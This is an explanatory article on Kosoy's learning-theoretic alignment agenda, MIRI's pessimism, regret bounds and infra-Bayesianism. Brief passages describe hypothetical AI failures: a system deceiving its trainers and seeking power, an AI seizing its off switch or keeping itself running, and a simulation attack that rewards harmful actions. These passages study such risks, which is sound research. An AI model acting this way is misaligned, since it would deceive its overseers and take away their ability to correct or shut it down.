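# The learning-theoretic alignment agenda and MIRI's pessimism about alignment research

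## MIRI, the alignment problem and the learning-theoretic agenda

The learning-theoretic agenda is a research program in artificial intelligence (AI) safety that Vanessa Kosoy set out in 2018 and restated in 2023. It aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that researchers could use to prove, under stated assumptions, that a given AI design will pursue what its users want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, helped fund the work. Over the same years, MIRI's leaders came to believe that alignment research, including their own, would not succeed before someone built a dangerous AI.

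### The alignment problem

Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what its users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) frames the problem as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". This is hard partly because developers seldom write down the behavior they want. Instead, they train a system by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure, and a good score is compatible with many different aims. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its research agenda *Learning Theory* that a model can do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere, for instance when its inputs change, when an adversary writes a hostile prompt or when the reward measured the wrong thing.

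Greater capability makes the mismatch more dangerous. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a position paper, a future system with greater general abilities than humans could learn to deceive its trainers to get higher reward and acquire goals that carry over to new situations and lead it to seek power.

Kosoy gave a more basic reason for the difficulty when Will Petillo interviewed her in December 2023. She argued that human values, such as love, friendship and a particular sense of beauty, come from accidents of evolution on one planet and are a tiny part of the values a mind could have. Brute-force search can find capable minds without understanding them, as evolution did when it produced the human brain, but it has no comparable tendency to find human values. Blind trial and error might therefore produce very capable agents long before anyone knows how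 to align them, and no one could learn from a failure that killed everyone. Kosoy wants aligned systems powerful enough to defend people against unaligned ones, so a program that is safe because it does nothing would not help. She granted that critics can always find some way that evolution, or any other precedent, differs from future AI. She hoped a good theory would either strengthen the case for danger or show that everyone can relax.

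### MIRI from 2000 to 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption once he looked into it, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment, which it called "the Friendly AI problem". From about 2006 to 2012, it mostly built communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning (MIRI, 2024). In 2013 it made agent foundations its main work.

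Agent foundations is the attempt to state mathematically what an agent is, what kinds of agent are possible and how they can reason. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued for this work on the grounds that an aligned system needs theory that a misaligned one does not, so the theory has to come early. A typical problem is logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one has not had time to check. For example, if a program will print a single number and nobody has run it yet, the probability that it prints 3 and the probability that it prints 7 should add up to at most 1. Someone who has looked at many digits of π should also come to expect 8 and 3 equally often, even without a proof. By early 2016 MIRI had a separate algorithm for each of these demands, but the two approaches seemed incompatible.

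MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) graded the year's research progress against the organization's expectations. Progress had been better than expected on logical uncertainty and worse than expected on error tolerance, which includes designing an AI that lets people correct it. The work was small in scale. The core research team grew from three people to six, and MIRI received about $1.6 million in contributions.

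MIRI began the next phase of its research in 2017, which Nate Soares, by then executive director, explained in *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018). The goal was still what he called deconfusion, being able to think about a topic without continually talking nonsense, but researchers now also wrote software to test ideas. In the most ambitious line of work, they sought a new basis for optimization as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small numerical corrections. Soares hoped that systems built on the new basis would be transparent from the start. He also expected the work to have room for good engineers, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician. MIRI kept most of the technical details private.

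After three years, Soares gave up on the engineering-heavy program as a main effort. He wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. Part of the reason was that the work was going too slowly for how soon he thought general AI might arrive. He could not tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Because the research was private, outsiders had little beyond this account by which to judge the failure. Kosoy's program was separate, and the same update named her work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may leave out the true environment, as one of MIRI's two most interesting pieces of public work that year.

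### Kosoy's agenda and her tie to MIRI

Kosoy began this work in her free time. She came across papers on mathematical models of general intelligence, then found LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, and began posting her own ideas there. She was then invited to workshops, and eventually, she told Petillo, MIRI offered to pay her for what she was already doing.

Kosoy was a MIRI research associate. Until 2015, associates had mostly been unpaid collaborators. That year MIRI made the role paid for researchers at other institutions who spent significant time on its projects, and it listed Kosoy among seven people who had contributed in that capacity. MIRI's *August 2018 newsletter* (2018) still gave her that title and reported that her newly published agenda had won a $7,500 AI Alignment Prize. Later funding included $100,000 for independent research on the agenda, which the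 Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grant-maker, announced in its *November 2020* grant report (2020). The fund's support let her work full time.

MIRI praised the research and paid for part of it, but Kosoy was an outside associate, not a full-time research fellow. In 2023 Petillo introduced her as an independent researcher supported by MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund. Both sometimes spoke more loosely. He asked about her work "at MIRI", and she compared her outlook with that of "other people in MIRI". By 2025 Kosoy listed her affiliations as the research organizations CORAL and ALTER and the Technion, an Israeli university where she was a doctoral student.

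The agenda is one approach within agent foundations. Kosoy builds on learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can find out and how much data it needs, and on neighboring fields such as control theory. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she informally defines an agent as a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans toward goals. She makes the definition broad enough to include people because an AI that is to infer human values needs some account of humans as agents who have them. In her view, a proof that a design is aligned would reduce the problem to checking the proof's assumptions, though it would not bring certainty.

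### Learning, regret and two slot machines

Most of the agenda's theorems concern a quantity called regret, which a small example can define. An agent has 1,000 rounds to play on two slot machines, A and B. In each round it chooses one machine, which pays one coin or nothing. The agent knows that one machine pays 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, but not which is which. Its two hypotheses are "A is the better machine" and "B is the better machine". Together they form its hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers possible.

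A player who knew the truth would stay on the better machine and win 600 coins on average. Regret is how far the agent falls short of that player:

regret under hypothesis h = (expected reward of the best policy for h) − (expected reward of the agent under h)

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this number that holds for every hypothesis in the class. Such a bound is hard to get because it must cover every hypothesis, as three ways of playing show.

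| How the agent plays | Regret if A is better | Regret if B is better | Ceiling for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Choose at random | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Try each machine 100 times, then keep to the one that paid more | under 23 | under 23 | 23 |

Always choosing A is perfect if A is better, but it has the worst guarantee of the three because the agent never responds to what it sees.

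The figure of 23 is the sum of two expected losses. During the trial period, the agent plays the worse machine 100 times and loses an average of 0.2 coins each time, or 20 coins in total. The agent may also choose the worse machine after the trial, which would lose it an average of 0.2 coins in each of the 800 remaining rounds, or 160 coins. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their expected values, the chance that the worse machine does at least as well during the trial is below 2 percent, so this mistake adds less than 3 coins to the expected loss.

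If the game lasts a million rounds and the agent tries each machine 300 times, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 62 coins. The game is a thousand times longer but the ceiling has less than tripled, so the maximum loss per round is close to zero. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses "learning" in this sense. An agent has learned a fact when its behavior is optimal given that fact, and a regret bound shows how quickly it gets there. Kosoy needs such results to find out whether an AI could learn human values from a practical amount of data. If the reward in the formula represents what the user cares about, a ceiling on regret also limits how badly the agent can fail the user.

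With slot machines, no single pull can ruin the player, and one of the two hypotheses is sure to be true. But in the real world, some actions do irreversible damage (Kosoy calls them traps), and the world is too complicated for any agent to have an exact description of it among its hypotheses. Standard regret bounds fail when there are traps, and for agents that plan ahead, learning theorists know much less about the case where every hypothesis is wrong. Much of the agenda's mathematics is an attempt to recover guarantees under these conditions.

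### Reachable, in time, and by whom

People who call alignment research hopeful or hopeless can be answering different questions. One is whether the research would eventually produce a solution if it went on long enough. Another is whether it will produce one before anyone builds a dangerous AI. A third is whether human beings as they now are can find one at all.

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was "fairly optimistic" that her agenda would lead to a solution, but that it was much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. She thought progress per hour of work had been good so far and no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole agenda, but most of the work remained.

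MIRI's published pessimism is mainly about time. In 2018 MIRI described its goal of clearing up the basic confusions before a catastrophe as "difficult, but possible". By 2024, having moved its main effort to policy and public communication, MIRI thought it very unlikely that the field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That judgment depends on how long the research will take and how long the world has, so a halt to AI development would improve the odds even without new theorems. Kosoy disagreed about how long the world has. She told Petillo that she expected multiple decades before AI posed an existential risk, and that this was the only reason she was less pessimistic than others in MIRI.

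These statements contain less about whether a solution is reachable at all. MIRI had counted among its achievements the understanding that an aligned AI is at least theoretically possible. One argument for this is that an AI with good goals would want to keep them, judging by those same goals. But such a machine could be possible without a research program ever finding out how to build it. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. Their plan makes little sense unless somebody can eventually solve the problem, but it offers little encouragement to a mathematician working on it now.

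MIRI's leaders believed that no solution to the alignment problem would come in time, yet MIRI kept supporting the learning-theoretic agenda, which Kosoy hoped would lead to one. How did these two views coexist for years, and how much evidence did either side have?

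## The argument that a rigorous solution can be reached

In her 2018 and 2023 statements of the agenda, Kosoy says far more about why alignment needs a mathematical theory of agents than about why anyone should expect to find one.

### Why experiments would not be enough

Kosoy takes cryptography as her model. Cryptographers can seldom prove unconditionally that a protocol is secure, so they prove that if a certain function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, no attacker with realistic computing power can break the protocol by any method. People who rely on the protocol can then worry about one assumption instead of an open-ended list of attacks. They can still undermine their own security by choosing a birthday as a password, as Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Likewise, an alignment proof would leave engineers to check that its assumptions hold in the machine they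 built, perhaps with help from physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. She wants to avoid relying on a chain of plausible steps, any of which may be wrong or rest on an unstated assumption.

She thinks testing cannot replace the proof, because tests on today's systems do not show how a larger system with a different design will behave unless someone can explain why the results should carry over. But she also wants experiments. In 2018 she expected them to supply numbers that no one could derive from first principles, and to serve as a last defense against errors in the analysis. She would also accept unproven shortcuts, as long as the worst they could do was leave the AI less capable than hoped.

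Her most sweeping argument is a dilemma about any aspect of intelligent agency that researchers do not understand. If an AI lacks it, the AI is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If the AI has it, nobody knows why or how, and since alignment is a small target, such a large unexplained factor will probably make the designers miss. Neither half is certain, and the first matters only to someone who needs the AI to protect all of humanity. If the dilemma holds, each important gap in the theory is likely to be fatal, so a partial theory is not enough, and researchers need some way of knowing when they have closed the last gap.

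None of this shows that a theory of agency exists, a question Kosoy took up in 2018. She thinks we can expect a tractable mathematical theory of intelligence, though not of Rococo architecture or the coastline of Africa. Her reasons are that intelligence, the ability to choose effectively in pursuit of goals when the environment is partly unknown, is a natural concept and has so much influence on the physical world. She conjectured that natural concepts have useful mathematical theories, and pointed to the record of the natural sciences and computer science.

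Human history gives Kosoy some further support. Evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they turned out to be able to design rockets. That would be a strange coincidence if intelligence were a set of unrelated tricks, each fitted to one ancestral problem. One reader of the 2018 statement suggested something in between, a large collection of innovations that each help with a fairly broad range of tasks. The reader compared this to the human body, which they thought was good at many physical jobs without having a simple core. Kosoy answered that the body does have a core (a spine, jointed limbs, hands with fingers) and that the rest mostly adds efficiency. She granted that the in-between view was plausible, but guessed that only a few of the innovations would matter to the coarse measures of performance that theorists use. The rocket example shows that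 human competence generalizes and that this needs explaining, but the explanation could still be too long or messy for a mathematician to use.

### AIXI and its five problems

The agenda starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. This weighting, called the Solomonoff prior, is a mathematical form of Occam's razor. As observations come in, AIXI updates the weights by the rules of probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how well an outcome meets the agent's goals.

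Kosoy sees the foundational part of her program as fixing five problems with AIXI. The most obvious is that no computer can run AIXI, and the simpler priors that computers can handle are too limited to describe the real world.

AIXI does as well as possible on average over its weighted collection of environments, but people live in only one universe, and AIXI may do badly there. Kosoy instead wants regret bounds, which give a guarantee for each environment, but traps and secret passwords rule out the obvious bounds. She and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to address the further problem that every hypothesis may be wrong, as she explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview.

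Value ontology, as she calls it, concerns the things an agent can care about. AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, whereas someone who wants fewer people to suffer from malaria cares about strangers they will never see. Having the agent estimate unseen facts from its observations would leave two problems. The estimate averages over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about it need not hold in the actual one. Each agent would also still have a utility function over its own observations, so there would be no way to state that an AI with cameras and a person with eyes want the same thing.

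AIXI also judges simplicity from its own point of view, which Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege. A physicist calls a theory simple when its basic equations are short, whereas AIXI prefers a short program for the pixels in its own camera. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives the example of an agent that takes seriously the idea that a constant of nature will double as soon as all its pixels turn the same color, because that hypothesis is short in the agent's own terms. Kosoy came to the problem through an attack that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described. In this attack, a hostile superintelligence simulates the AI's surroundings so that the AI thinks it is probably inside the simulation, and then makes the simulated world reward harmful actions.

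The last problem is that a theory of ideal agents does not identify the agents that actually exist, including human users, or show what they want. A well-known obstacle is that any behavior maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly that behavior. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued on similar grounds that behavior alone cannot reveal an agent's values.

Kosoy's answer is to charge for contrived goals. Her tentative measure of agency tries every combination of a goal and a set of starting beliefs, and keeps the highest value of this difference:

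(length of the shortest program that does at least as well at the goal) − (length of the description of the goal and beliefs)

Suppose that the shortest program that wins at chess as well as a given program does is 1,000 bits long, and that describing the goal of winning and the given program's starting beliefs takes 50 bits (these numbers are invented). If we interpret the program as trying to win, its score is 1,000 minus 50, or 950. If we instead give it the contrived goal "make exactly the moves this program makes", the goal takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so the score is about zero. A rock's whole behavior can be described in 5 bits, so its score can't be much above 5 under any interpretation.

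The measure has a precise definition, but Kosoy knew only a few of its properties in 2023. She hoped that a strongly agentic system would have an essentially unique utility function, and stated a version of this as a conjecture for agents that behave exactly like AIXI. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* found a counterexample. If an agent never chooses some action, we can change the utility of everything that would follow it to zero, and the agent's behavior still maximizes the altered function. Two quite different utility functions therefore fit the same agent. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated and suggested repairs. The counterexample matters because a highly capable AI would have to evaluate courses of action its user would never take, and the user's behavior gives the least evidence about what the user wants in those cases.

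### Physicalist Superimitation, step by step

Physicalist Superimitation is Kosoy's proposal for combining these pieces. An AI receives a description of how a person makes choices, works out the person's goals, and pursues them much better than the person could. Copying the person would not be enough. In 2018, Kosoy gave the example that she would refuse to play the chess champion Garry Kasparov for $100 because she would lose. An AI that could beat him would need to know whether she refused for that reason, because she did not want the money, or because she thought playing chess was wrong.

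The word "physicalist" refers to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework that removes the agent's privileged viewpoint. Its hypotheses describe the whole universe, and the basic facts are about which computations the universe runs. Ogren explains the idea with 7 × 9. If no person or calculator in a physical history ever multiplied the numbers, and no one laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, then nothing in that history depends on the answer, and it would be equally consistent with an answer of 16 or 42. The universe has run the computation only if its history rules out every answer except 63. On this view, a person is a very large computation, and asking whether someone has had a certain experience means asking whether the universe has run that part of the computation. All physicalist agents have preferences over the same kind of fact, so it is easy to say what it means for two of them to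 have the same goals.

The AI would then proceed as follows for each hypothesis about the universe:

1. Find the agents. The physicalist framework gives the computations that the universe runs, and the agency measure picks out those that count as agents.
2. Find the user. Suppose the AI starts up in a room where one person reads its screen and a camera shows it that person. The two then influence each other more quickly and directly than the AI and any other agent do. If a hypothesis contains no such person, or several, the AI discards it.
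3. Infer the user's utility function, using only the user's life before the AI could influence it. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing the user into someone easier to please.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility across all the hypotheses, scoring each hypothesis by the values of the user it contains.

Kosoy also sketched a refinement in which the possible users bargain with one another, starting from the policy in step 4. All of this specifies what the AI should optimize, but not an algorithm that a computer could follow. She expected to describe a feasible algorithm only after much more foundational work.

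She raised a difficulty with step 3 herself. Her theory would presumably recover a utility function exactly only for a perfect agent, which already makes the best choices and has no use for the AI. With an imperfect agent, errors in the inference could cancel out whatever the AI gains by optimizing better. Her preferred solution is to model the AI as having the user's goals and better computing hardware, so that it can work out consequences that the user cannot. She has not shown that the gain would exceed the error.

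### What the proof would have to establish

Kosoy's criterion for alignment is that the AI should approximately maximize

E_b[U | π]

over its available policies π, where U is the user's utility function and E_b is the expected value according to the user's beliefs b. It may seem odd to hold a superior intelligence to a person's beliefs. But b stands for the beliefs the person starts with, and an AI that starts from the same place and sees more evidence will reach better conclusions. Someone deciding which AI to switch on can judge only by their own beliefs, and by those beliefs this AI is the best choice.

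Getting U right is close to what alignment researchers call outer alignment, which means giving a system the right objective. Getting b right is related to inner alignment, which means preventing a system from developing other aims during training. In learning theory, an inner agent with such aims is a hypothesis the AI has come to trust. If the AI starts from beliefs very different from the user's, it may settle on a hypothesis the user would have rejected and act on it, with catastrophic results.

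Kosoy relies on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture to argue that the AI and the user would agree about the world. According to this conjecture, two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. AIXI-like agents can fail to reach similar beliefs under these conditions. If Alice is powerful and Bob is not, hostile simulators have more reason to simulate Alice's life, so Alice should think it more likely than Bob does that she is in a simulation. This difference disappears for physicalist agents. A convincing simulation of Alice's life has to include Bob, whom she sees every day, so Bob expects to be in it too.

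The conjecture is still informal. The physicalist framework has no rule for updating beliefs, so "similar beliefs after the evidence" does not yet have an exact meaning. Simulators might also need only a crude simulation of Bob, one that would fool Alice but that Bob would not recognize as himself. Kosoy can apply the conjecture to a human user only if a human counts as a physicalist agent, which she considers unclear.

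For some years the framework also required an agent's preferences to obey a monotonicity principle, under which the universe can never become worse by running more computations. The destruction of everything would then be the worst possible outcome, and adding another world could never be bad, even a world full of suffering. Most people disagree, so the framework seemed to exclude humans. An AI restricted to such preferences would ignore a user's wish that certain things never happen. In 2023 Kosoy considered several ways around the problem, including treating humans as a different kind of agent from the AI, but none satisfied her. She later called the problem by far the biggest issue with the framework.

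Kosoy proposed a fix in 2024. The old mathematics always left open the possibility that the universe was running every computation. The new version assumes that a computation is not running unless the hypothesis gives a reason why it must be, which removes the monotonicity requirement. Ogren, who is Kosoy's husband and credits her with the mathematics, published full definitions and proofs in 2025. Under the new definition, however, ruling out some possibilities about physics and computation can create new ones, which should never happen. In one small example, an agent that begins in complete ignorance ends up certain that computation and physics are unrelated. Kosoy also thinks a trace of the old problem remains, because an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot become confident that it is not.

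This episode is some of the better evidence for her optimism, because a better definition removed the framework's worst known flaw. But the progress was in stating the problem. Ogren names the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap, because nobody has yet settled what regret should mean for a physicalist agent, let alone proved a bound on it.

| Part of the argument | State of the work |
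|---|---|
| Measure of agency | Tentative definition with a few known properties |
| Recovering one utility function from behavior | First conjecture false; repairs proposed |
| Which computations the universe runs | Defined, with proofs; monotonicity removed |
| Identifying the user | Informal |
| Physicalist Agreement Conjecture | Informal |
| Regret bounds for physicalist agents | None as of April 2025 |
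| Proof that the whole design is aligned | None |

### Whether people have utility functions

Critics often tell Kosoy that the plan cannot work because humans are irrational and have no utility function to infer. She replies that people treat their own irrationality as a mistake and tend to change their behavior when they learn about it, unless the matter is too small to be worth the effort. This suggests to her that people do have real preferences, and that their errors come from limited time, limited information or noise. She also suspects that much of the research on irrational behavior would not replicate.

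Her other answer is that the question of alignment already assumes that people have values. Asking whether an AI is safe, or which design to build, means asking what would be good by somebody's standards. A critic who denies that humans have anything like coherent values therefore has no standard by which to call an AI misaligned. She compares human values to the sun's center of mass, a concept astronomers use without trouble even though no one can specify exactly which particles belong to the sun. If people turn out to consist of several competing agents, or to want different things at different times, she would extend the theory, but only after researchers had understood the simple version and seen it fail.

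The second answer works against the claim that there are no human values. It is weaker against the claim that human values are real but too vague or too changeable for an AI to optimize hard. Astronomers can tolerate a little vagueness about the sun because it hardly affects their conclusions, but a powerful optimizer might seek out cases where two reasonable interpretations of a person's values differ. In 2018 Kosoy maintained that any remaining ambiguity would have no great moral significance, but this would have to follow from the theory.

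### Byrnes's doubts

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-like AI, wrote a sympathetic critique of the agenda in 2021. He wrote that many researchers start from an algorithm that might lead to general AI and look for ways to make it safe, whereas Kosoy starts from a guarantee that would be enough for safety and looks for algorithms that provably meet it.

His main example was what she calls the Hippocratic principle, under which the AI should not make things worse, in the user's own judgment, than they would have been without it. Suppose the user expects a 1 percent chance of disaster in the next hour if left alone. The AI samples five plans that the user might plausibly have followed and carries out the one it rates highest. Even if the AI badly misjudges which plans are dangerous, the chance that any of the five is disastrous is at most 5 percent. The AI can weigh this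 added risk against the expected benefit and hand control back to the user when the risk is not worth taking. The argument assumes that the user's forecasts are well calibrated and that the AI has a reasonably accurate model of what the user would do.

Byrnes did not think the choice of starting point was very important, since either route could lead to the same theorem. He was bothered that Kosoy's proofs hardly mentioned the failures that alignment researchers worry about, such as an AI that takes control of its own off switch. If a regret bound guarantees good performance, and seizing the switch would count as bad performance, then the problem seems to vanish. He found this too easy and suspected that the hard part was hidden somewhere. Kosoy replied with the comparison to cryptography. A security proof does not list the possible attacks either, but it is still difficult because researchers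 have to find the protocol and defend the assumptions.

Byrnes had a more specific worry, that the hard part might be how an AI comes up with new ideas. An AI that outperforms its user at, say, alignment research has to have ideas that the user has not had yet. Byrnes thought this required a goal-directed search through possible thoughts, in which the system finds some thoughts rewarding and pursues them. Such a search could develop aims of its own, such as keeping itself running so that it can go on learning. He therefore expected that capable algorithms would either have no provable regret bound or have one whose proof dealt with these dangers at length.

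Kosoy agreed with Byrnes about the search and was already trying to formalize it, in a model where an agent chooses which computations to run as well as how to act in the world. She rejected his suggestion that she had a particular class of simple algorithms in mind. She claimed that any real learning algorithm must have regret that shrinks toward zero relative to some natural prior, and she thought that this included deep learning, although nobody could yet say which prior it was. The agenda would then not depend on any one design. But Byrnes's doubt remains for trained neural networks until someone can describe the prior, because without that description a user can't tell whether the prior favors hypotheses they would reject.

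### From an informal model to a machine

Kosoy's plan begins with reasonably good solutions to the five foundational problems and any others that come up. Physicalist Superimitation, which was an informal model in 2023, would mature mostly after that. Its next stage is a toy model that is fully rigorous but makes wildly unrealistic assumptions, perhaps including unlimited computing power. Researchers would then replace the assumptions one at a time until they had a design that people could conceivably build in a utopian scenario, for example if all other AI development stopped and they had 100 years to get the system going. Other sciences would supply whatever facts about brains or physics the design required. Finally, engineers would build either an algorithm with formally verified guarantees or a looser one with a convincing argument that its departures from the theory did not matter.

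Nate Soares had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding more people to a program helps little. Kosoy thought her own program was an exception because it had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. Her later work has mostly been on the plan's first stage. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, her undated request for money to hire a third researcher at CORAL, lists three current subjects: how learners can exploit the way the world is built out of parts, how agents can reason about their own reasoning, and how several agents interact. It describes Physicalist Superimitation as "one candidate approach".

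That description fits what she wrote in 2023, when she called the case for a general theory much more robust than the case for this particular design. She expected the theory to help with other proposals too, including debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. So the agenda could still succeed if Physicalist Superimitation failed. But the design is her only worked-out account of how the theory could lead to an aligned AI. Without it, the hope for a solution rests on the more general expectation that understanding agents will make one possible.

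The design depends mostly on inferring an imperfect agent's values accurately enough for a stronger agent to act on them. The agreement conjecture can at best ensure that the AI and its user see the world the same way, which doesn't help much if the AI is wrong about what the user wants. A theorem about that inference, even for a very simple kind of imperfect agent, would do more to justify Kosoy's optimism than further refinements to the physicalist framework.

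## What has been proved about infra-Bayesian learning and regret

Kosoy and Appel designed infra-Bayesianism to remove one obstacle to regret bounds, the mismatch between a complicated world and the agent's hypotheses. It does not remove two other obstacles, traps and secret passwords.

### Traps, passwords and incomplete hypotheses

An agent plays a game of T rounds in one of two possible environments. In the first, it receives a coin every round if it begins by going left, and never receives anything if it begins by going right. In the second, the outcomes are reversed. An agent that knew the environment would earn T coins. If the agent goes left with probability p, its regret is (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. A longer game doesn't help, because the agent can only find out which environment it is in by making the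 move that may lose it every coin.

David Matolcsi uses a version of this example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) and concludes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to act in a world that may contain traps. Matolcsi is a mathematician by training who studied infra-Bayesianism for three and a half months with Kosoy as his mentor.

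An agent that doesn't know a password can lose a lot, even when it can recover from every mistake. Suppose that in each round it types a 20-bit password and receives a coin if the password is right. There are 1,048,576 possible passwords, but specifying any one of them adds only about 20 bits to the description of the game. The agent can do no better than try them in turn. Averaged over all the passwords, it fails about 524,000 times before it succeeds, so for at least one password its expected loss is that large. In a long enough game this is a small loss per round, but each additional bit doubles the total loss. With 60 bits, an agent making a million guesses a second would need about 18,000 years on average to find the password.

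A theorist can respond by restricting the class of hypotheses or by letting the regret bound vary with the hypothesis. If an agent's regret, averaged over its prior, is at most R, then its regret under a hypothesis with prior probability q is at most R/q. If the hypotheses are a million equally likely passwords, the bound for each one is a million times R.

The remaining difficulty is nonrealizability: the true environment may not be in the hypothesis class at all. Brittany Gelb, who has written an introduction to the theory, first for MIRI and then for CORAL, gives an example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. An agent assumes that it is watching independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely. It therefore estimates the chance of heads as

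(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which is a tolerable approximation. But it never settles if each run is twice as long as the last: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the run of 1,024 heads, the agent puts the chance of another head at two-thirds, but the next 2,048 flips are all tails. By the end of those, it puts the chance of another tail at two-thirds, and the next 4,096 flips are all heads.

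A regret bound for a class of environments also doesn't guarantee good performance outside that class, as Matolcsi shows with a deliberately foolish agent. Each round, a coin is flipped and the agent chooses between a free action and one that costs a coin, regardless of the flips. It takes the costly action until the flips break the pattern heads, tails, heads, tails, and the free action ever after. If the flips are independent, the pattern soon breaks, and the expected total cost is under 3 coins whatever the bias. The agent therefore satisfies an excellent regret bound for the class of coins with independent flips. But if the flips alternate forever, it pays every round. Matolcsi concedes that the agent is contrived, but a guarantee has to exclude contrived failures too.

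A bigger hypothesis class does not solve the problem, because no agent can have a complete model of a world that includes the agent itself. If it perfectly predicted its own next move, it could read the prediction and do the opposite.

One reader of Gelb's post objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. For example, it is computationally hard to find the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or the largest group with no connections. Yet an agent can easily tell which of these a machine is computing by giving it a network of n points with every pair connected. The answer is n for the first problem and 1 for the second. The reply was that such cases are rare, and that nobody could write down a class that contains an exact description of the universe and is also feasible to learn.

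### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Kosoy and Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, presented infra-Bayesianism as a solution to this problem in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but not the people in the house, who may also change their behavior in response to what the robot did yesterday.

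A hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action. A credal set is a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. Convex means the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means it includes its boundary, so a worst member exists. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is in the set for the chosen action in every round. The distribution may vary arbitrarily within the set from round to round and may depend on the agent's past behavior.

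Given a credal set Ψ and a reward f, the agent counts on the smallest expected reward that the set allows:

E_Ψ[f] = min { E_μ[f] : μ in Ψ }

It then chooses the action for which this minimum is highest, which is called the maximin rule. Kosoy and Appel picture an opponent named Murphy, who picks the distribution from the set to make the agent do badly.

Suppose arm A of a slot machine pays one coin with a probability between 0.4 and 1, and arm B pays one coin with probability 0.5. In the worst case, A pays with probability 0.4 and B with 0.5, so an agent using the maximin rule picks B. A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over A's range expects an average of 0.7 coins per pull from A, and so picks A.

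Over 1,000 rounds, the hypothesis promises the agent 500 coins. Infra-Bayesian regret is the amount by which the agent can fall short of such a promise:

regret under M = max over environments consistent with M of (T × V(M) − expected total reward)

Here V(M) is the reward per round that hypothesis M guarantees to an agent that plays the best arm under M. An agent that always pulls B has zero regret, even if A would have given a reward every time.

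That is a low standard for a single hypothesis, but it rises as the class grows, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the class also includes the hypothesis that A pays with probability at least 0.9, and A in fact pays with probability 0.95. Both hypotheses are true, and the new one guarantees 900 coins, so an agent with low regret under both must earn close to 900. It can do this only by trying A and learning how well it pays. In general, as Appel and Kosoy point out, a low-regret agent earns about as much as the highest payoff guaranteed by any true hypothesis, or more.

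Researchers who study adversarial environments usually compare the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that comparison because Tian and colleagues (2021) showed that, in some environments where the opponent controls what happens next, regret measured in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. The regret bounds discussed here need only credal sets, whereas the full theory also adds an offset to each probability distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) stresses this difference when describing its simulations.

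Gelb shows what the maximin rule can gain with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer, and a skilled predictor called Omega decides which one to ask. The player may bet or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his own choice of answer has no influence on the truth, sees an even chance and an expected gain of 5 cents. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask him one that he will get wrong. His real expectation is

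0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega's choice relates to the answers. For any way of betting, her credal set includes a distribution under which she loses money, so she refuses to bet and keeps her dollar. Bob could also avoid losing money by giving up his assumption about causes, but then he would have to believe something strange about the world.

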